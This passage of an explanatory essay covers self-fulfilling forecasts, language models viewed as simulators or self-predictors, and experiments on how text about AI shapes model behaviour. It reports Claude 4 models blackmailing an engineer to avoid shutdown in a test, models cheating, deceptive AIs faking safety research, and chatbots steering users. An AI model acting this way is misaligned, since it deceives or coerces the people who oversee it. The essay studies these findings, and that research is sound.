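A range of 10% to 20% is enough for a regulator who would intervene only if the chance of a run exceeded 25%, but not for one who would intervene at 15%. The range is also less precise than a single number, with no benefit here, because this bank's only fixed point is 20% and a Scaffold would have had no others to choose from. Heitzig proves that the answer shrinks to a single number when the system is passive, but a reactive system with only one fixed point can still get a range.

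The approach is better justified for systems with several fixed points, but the ranges it gives can be wide and sensitive to small errors. If the start-up met the assumptions of the interval version, a baseline of 79% would give a range from 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would give one from 81% to 90%. A two-point error in estimating the baseline, which is what happens without a forecast, could therefore turn an encouraging range into one that is almost uninformative.

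Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version, which includes every forecast that would come true. For the start-up, it gives a range from 10% to 90%. A founder could still learn from this range that her prospects depend heavily on what people believe about them, which a single forecast of 50% for a passive system would not imply.

However, the two versions lead to different outcomes. In Heitzig's worked example, the founder's chance of success depends on the midpoint and width of the announced range. Under his formula, the chance is about 41% if the oracle announces the even-handed range, about 22% if it announces the smallest set, and 40% if it says nothing.

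So a rule with no discretion can still nearly halve the founder's chances, and somebody has to choose the rule. Heitzig calls this choice a real modelling decision. His method prevents the oracle from making it separately for each founder, according to what it has learned to prefer. Whether this is better than a Scaffold that openly favours less harmful forecasts depends on whether people can agree on what counts as harm.

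Heitzig suggests that the Scientist AI's Scaffold could use his rule to choose without discretion, though he notes that the Scaffold releases one output while his oracle reports a set. He also suggests using ranges to check for harm. The system could release an answer if the whole range was below the limit, and defer to a person if the range straddled it.

### Reactions to answers nobody has given

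The Scientist AI and Heitzig's oracle both require an estimate of how people would react to an answer before it is given. To check whether 10%, 60% and 90% satisfy the consistency condition, the Predictor must estimate the chance of a run if each were reported. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately "remains an open problem". Heitzig's mathematics takes f as given, and he lists estimating it among his open questions, since we can observe the outcome only for the report the oracle actually makes.

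The condition only requires the forecast to match the Predictor's beliefs about the reaction, so an honest Predictor can satisfy it and still publish a false forecast. Suppose it thinks depositors are equally likely to respond as in f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p or to ignore the newspaper, which would leave the chance of a run at 10%. Its expected chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.25p, which equals p at about 13%, so it publishes that figure. The true chance after publication is either about 17% or 10%.

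Heitzig's oracle needs even more information, because it must know how people react to ranges. There are 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100, but 5,151 intervals with whole-number ends (counting single numbers), and few newspapers have published any of these as a forecast of a bank run. The assumptions behind the interval version reduce the information needed to the baseline and a short series of single forecasts. But it would take data to establish whether a vague forecast unsettles people more than a precise one.

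Randomly varying published forecasts could help measure some of these reactions. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its outcome, and adding the results to the training data. They also require every mechanism in the Predictor's model of the future to be identical to one in its model of the past, much as the same laws of physics apply at all times.

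Economists made a similar assumption when they looked for deep parameters in tastes and technology, and Lucas would not have objected to it at that level. But depositors' response to a printed number also depends on what they think the number means, which they will learn from the oracle's record.

Depositors will also learn the rule that selects the Scaffold's answers. If they find out that it always prints the calmest forecast that can come true, they may stop treating 10% as news about the bank. The forecast that was consistent under their old reaction may then no longer be so. Publishing the rule, as the auditing requirement encourages, at least gives depositors a stable rule to understand, which Lucas considered the best condition for predicting what people will do. But records collected before the oracle existed can't show what depositors will do once they understand the rule.

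## Language models as simulators, and what changes when people respond

Most people who ask an AI system about their bank use a chatbot, not an oracle designed to give probabilities. Engineers make a chatbot by training a language model to continue text, then training it further to act as a helpful assistant. Knowing what training on text prediction alone produces helps us judge whether a chatbot will steer its readers.

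Suppose a depositor tells a chatbot that a neighbour has heard rumours about her bank, and asks if her savings are safe. The chatbot advises her to move them as a precaution. She asks how, and it offers to make the transfer for her.

### A law of physics for text

In *Simulators* (2022), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. If a student fails an exam, the failure reflects the student's knowledge of the course, even though the laws of physics govern every movement of the pen. Similarly, janus argued, a language model is a rule for how text continues, and the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, obey that rule.

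A program produces text by picking the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the passage, and repeating. Starting from the depositor's question, one run may produce a nervous adviser who tells her to move her money, and another may produce a calm one who tells her to ignore gossip. Each adviser has opinions and aims, and the model can continue either one. The general claim, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

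If the model were instead an agent that valued accurate prediction, it might try to make its text easier to predict, for example by drawing the depositor into a repetitive conversation. janus saw no reason to expect this, because GPT "does not generate rollouts during training", where a rollout is a passage the model produces by sampling one word after another. Pretraining therefore can't reward a rollout for its effects.

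This part of the account assumes a passive source, which is correct for pretraining on a fixed archive. The comparison with physics makes a similar assumption. Physics stays the same when people learn about it, but people's replies depend on who they think is talking to them, so a rule that fits conversations between people may fit conversations with a chatbot less well. janus acknowledged that many different "laws" might predict the training text equally well but disagree about new situations, as Sargent's reduced forms do after a change of policy. So a model with no incentive to influence the depositor could still be wrong about what she will do next.

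### Why predicting people can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the word "simulator" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He mainly argued against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as 3,233, 53 and 61. The person who wrote the page chose 53 and 61 and multiplied them. The model is given 3,233 first and has to find the factors, which is far harder than multiplying them when the numbers are large. Predicting scientific papers is similar, because the researchers only had to report the results that the model has to predict.

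He also compared the model to an actress who plays a man prone to mistakes. She has to know which mistakes he would make, but knowing them doesn't make her prone to them. A model could likewise write convincing lines for the depositor's misinformed neighbour while internally representing the bank's finances accurately. A character's ignorance is therefore weak evidence about what the model could work out.

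Some readers replied that the two descriptions are compatible, because the model alone is a predictor and the model plus the sampling loop is a simulator. That is mostly right, but one commenter used cryptographic codes to show that a good predictor can be a poor simulator. Prime factors show the same thing. Suppose a model generates a list of very large numbers, each followed by its factors. A faithful simulation of such a list's author would choose two primes first and then write down their product. But training scores the prediction of each digit in turn, and a model that had already chosen two primes would put nearly all its probability on their product, which would almost never be the number in the training text. Training therefore favours a model that writes plausible digits and then factors that don't match them, so the text looks right at each step even though the process behind it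 is nothing like the author's.

Another commenter objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. The commenter argued that human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. What matters, on this view, is what a system with limited resources learns, and we can't tell that from the difficulty of its task. People try to predict lottery numbers, for example, without getting any better at it. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that being human isn't enough to solve the model's task. This refutes the idea that models are limited to human ability, but it leaves open how they arrive at their predictions. It also concerns text that already exists, and the depositor hasn't finished writing.

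### From the archive to a real conversation

When the chatbot answers her, each word it samples becomes part of its own input. The simulator account fits this well, since the sampling loop turns predictions into characters, and it correctly implies that a nervous opening will lead to a nervous reply. But if the chatbot happens to write that the bank has been losing money, it may continue like someone who had evidence for the claim, which is the mistake in the prize-and-frog game.

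A capable model may also recognise text as its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, includes a short article on the future of AI that a version of GPT-3.5 wrote and ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". Once a model treats a text as its own, the most likely continuation is whatever it would write next, so any continuation is an accurate prediction. The simulator account then gives no way to tell which one to expect. Hubinger and colleagues hope that models will learn to continue such a text as if it had appeared on the internet. They expect AI companies to work on this anyway, because a model that only predicts itself is not very useful.

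The model can predict fairly well that the depositor will reply by asking what to do, because the archive contains many people reacting to worrying advice. The simulator account still explains the wording of the conversation, but it explains the effects less well. A human adviser usually talks to one client at a time, whereas a popular chatbot may give similar advice to ten thousand depositors in a morning. If those depositors act on it, they could start a bank run, and later users would then be asking their questions during the run. The model may have learned about bank runs from history books, but not about runs started by a chatbot.

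Then the chatbot makes the transfer. In a story, a sentence is enough to move the money, but with a real account, a program carries out the chatbot's command and the bank's computer returns a new balance or an error message. Treating the model as a simulator still lets us predict which command the character will give, including a foolish one that suits the story. But the bank's computer doesn't follow the model's rule, so the model's prediction of what the command will do may be wrong.

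Finally, the company may save the conversation and use it for training. If the next model only learns to predict the saved text, training still doesn't reward steering, but the source is no longer passive. If the chatbot's answers have made advice to move money more common in new text, the next model will give that advice more often, much like the newspaper that printed last month's frequency. We can use the simulator account to predict each model's behavior from its training text, but not to explain how that text came about. If the company instead rewards replies that depositors rated highly, training evaluates the consequences of sampled text, and janus's reason for not expecting steering no longer applies.

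### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Hubinger and colleagues accept much of the simulator account and ask how people could use such a model safely. They compare its training data to a camera's output, because the model learns to predict what text the data-collection process will pick up from the world. A prompt is like a piece of footage, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. They suggest writing prompts that lead the model to predict useful work by people, such as AI safety research.

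This goes wrong if the most likely author isn't a person. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 probably had human players, while one from 2022 almost certainly had a computer playing. Suppose a prompt consists of the title page of a complete solution to AI safety, dated next year. The model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people finding a solution by then, and 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a deceptive AI that would publish a fake one to manipulate readers. A fake solution is then ten times as likely as a real one, so the model will mostly predict what the deceptive AI would write, whether or not such an AI exists. That prediction could do harm even if the model were no more capable than a person.

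The simplest remedy is to request less ambitious work. If people had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the requested work, a human author would be 100 times as likely as the deceptive AI. Users could also split a problem into modest parts and ask about each one separately. But they couldn't safely feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight also looks like the work of an AI.

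Another option is a prompt that describes a world where powerful AI is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a deceptive AI could fake the evidence for such a disaster, so prompts about the future can't remove the probability the model gives to such an AI already existing. Training only on older text would lower that probability but make the model less useful. Engineers might also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model would then never predict an AI author, but a deceptive AI could get around this by persuading people to write the text for it.

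A model that predicts the future may also have to predict the effects of predictions. Suppose the depositor asks the chatbot to write next month's newspaper report on her bank, and thousands of other people ask for the same report. What the chatbot writes now partly determines what happens to the bank. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might search for a report that would come true, and favour one that made events easy to predict. People might bring about what a model forecasts even when it is bad for them. If a trusted model predicts that a share will fall, investors would do better as a group by holding it, but each does better by selling.

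Hubinger and colleagues consider having a language model predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, as the counterfactual oracle does. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so a prompt describing a world where they do may lead the model to give more weight to the possibility that a deceptive AI has already taken control. Other AI systems might also work out what the unread forecast would have been and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer prompts about worlds with no powerful AI. Prompts about the past could also help, although the model's predictions might still be constrained to lead to its own existence.

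They would like a model that ignores every effect of its own predictions, a property close to the later idea of consequence invariance. They don't know how to train one, because a prediction can have effects through readers, other AI systems, or models that reason as it does.

These remedies suit a researcher who can choose each prompt carefully, but they don't help the depositor much, because her chatbot's prompt states that an AI assistant is speaking. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI, and a chatbot's usual prompt does roughly that.

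### When a prediction is also an action

A newer view, from 2026, treats a chatbot as a self-predictor whose outputs close a control loop. A thermostat closes a simple loop by measuring a room's temperature and turning on the heating if the room is colder than its setting. On this view, a chatbot predicts how events will go, including its own actions, and its words and commands bring events into line with those predictions.

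An action is then a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I will pick up that glass", unlike "the sun will rise". A goal is an outcome the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty.

When the chatbot predicts that it will move the depositor's savings, the prediction produces the command that moves them. Both this forecast and the forecast that it will leave the savings alone are fixed points, so accuracy doesn't determine which one it makes. On the self-predictor view, that depends on the model's expectations about what kind of character it is.

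Tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team fit this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. Its behaviour depended heavily on how it interpreted the scenario, and it was more likely to behave badly if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation than if it thought it was a trap. A system with a fixed aim, such as avoiding deletion, should be less sensitive to these interpretations. But the simulator account also implies that the setting shapes the character, so the result doesn't favour one view over the other.

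The two views differ more over stability. A simulator has no aims of its own, while a self-predictor's expectations about itself persist from one conversation to the next. These expectations come largely from training after pretraining, which also makes some continuations, such as instructions for building weapons, very unlikely. The self-predictor view still lacks a full mathematical model, and its definition of a goal leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

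Reinforcement learning makes it harder to regard everything a chatbot does as prediction. Suppose that, after pretraining, the model reassures worried depositors 70% of the time and advises them to move their money 30% of the time. Users give reassurance an average rating of 1 and the other advice 0.5. Training that maximised ratings alone would end with reassurance every time. Engineers often add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. The best policy then multiplies each old probability by e^(rating/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.5,

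share of reassurance = 0.7e² / (0.7e² + 0.3e) ≈ 0.86

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, as if the model had updated its prediction on evidence that users would like the reply. Hubinger and colleagues think models trained this way may still be predictors, though they are unsure. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, argue instead that reinforcement learning builds an agent on top of the simulator. The formula doesn't show which view is right, because it gives only the probabilities that perfect training would reach. Either way, training makes reassurance more common because depositors like it, whether or not the bank is sound.

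### Stories about AI as forecasts of AI

If a chatbot acts on expectations about what AI assistants do, the text that formed those expectations affects its behavior. Novels and research papers describe AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from such text that AI systems behave badly and then behaves that way itself. Here the AI is the reactive system, because people's forecasts about AI become training data for later models.

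Critics warned the AI Futures Project that *AI 2027*, its scenario about AI systems that pursue their own goals, might cause the misalignment the group hoped to prevent. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that training after pretraining matters much more. It noted that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like a science-fiction robot. The group expected bad behaviour to come mainly from training that rewards success at hard tasks, which it thought would use a growing share of computing power.

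The AI Futures Project also discussed a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often cheats on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but most of the effect disappeared after even simple further training aimed at its behaviour. The AI Futures Project added that one more scenario is a tiny fraction of the training text, and that if the problem did turn out to be serious, AI companies could filter their data or add a million stories about AI behaving well.

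*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies. It compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds, and replaced it with other text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents (about 1% of the total) in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems chose the bad option in one model's documents and the good option in the other's.

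The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option. In one dilemma, based on *AI 2027*, the model had to choose between designing a successor that would follow the developers' goals and one that would secretly follow the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 dilemmas based on articles and similar sources, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks.

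| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices on article questions | Bad choices on textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same further training to act as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had read ordinary text still chose badly on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good behaviour. The timing of this reading made little difference. In another comparison after the further training, a model that had read documents about good behaviour throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had read about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of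 pretraining.

These results are much better evidence for self-fulfilling good behaviour than for self-fulfilling bad behaviour. The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on the questions they covered, and not at all on the others. After the further training, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Random answers would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect weak preferences more than bad ones. The filtered model gives better evidence that existing text does some harm, because it made fewer bad choices on both sets of questions. But Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

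The experiment also doesn't show that a single scenario is dangerous. In the main stage of pretraining, a model read 5 billion tokens of invented documents, and a 20,000-token story would be one part in 250,000 of that.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) then tested the same documents on a model closer to commercial ones, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original dilemmas, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. In most chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and models trained on either kind behaved at least as well as one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, they did not differ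 significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, whichever choice they describe.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models, in a fictional test scenario, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The test gave the models tools, but nearly all their safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The paper concludes that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Here the simulator account predicts behaviour well, even though the model had tools.

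The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for the blackmail. The experiments don't quite show this, because the researchers added good text without removing the bad, and good text might reduce blackmail whatever its original cause.

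The findings from OpenAI and Anthropic don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI used invented cases about AI systems in general and left out safety training. Many of Anthropic's documents described Claude by name, and Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour.

Some of Anthropic's results also support the AI Futures Project. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude gave people careful advice on ethical problems nearly eliminated misbehaviour on these tests. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, likewise found that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the topics used in training. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they were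 trained on beforehand. Text about AI therefore probably matters most in situations that later training doesn't cover, which are also the ones developers are least likely to have foreseen.

Most experiments by Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so those models couldn't have read about it. Newer models may have read about the test, the explanations for the blackmail and the attempts to prevent it. If one of them declines to blackmail the engineer, researchers will have to work out whether it would also behave well in a situation nobody has written about.
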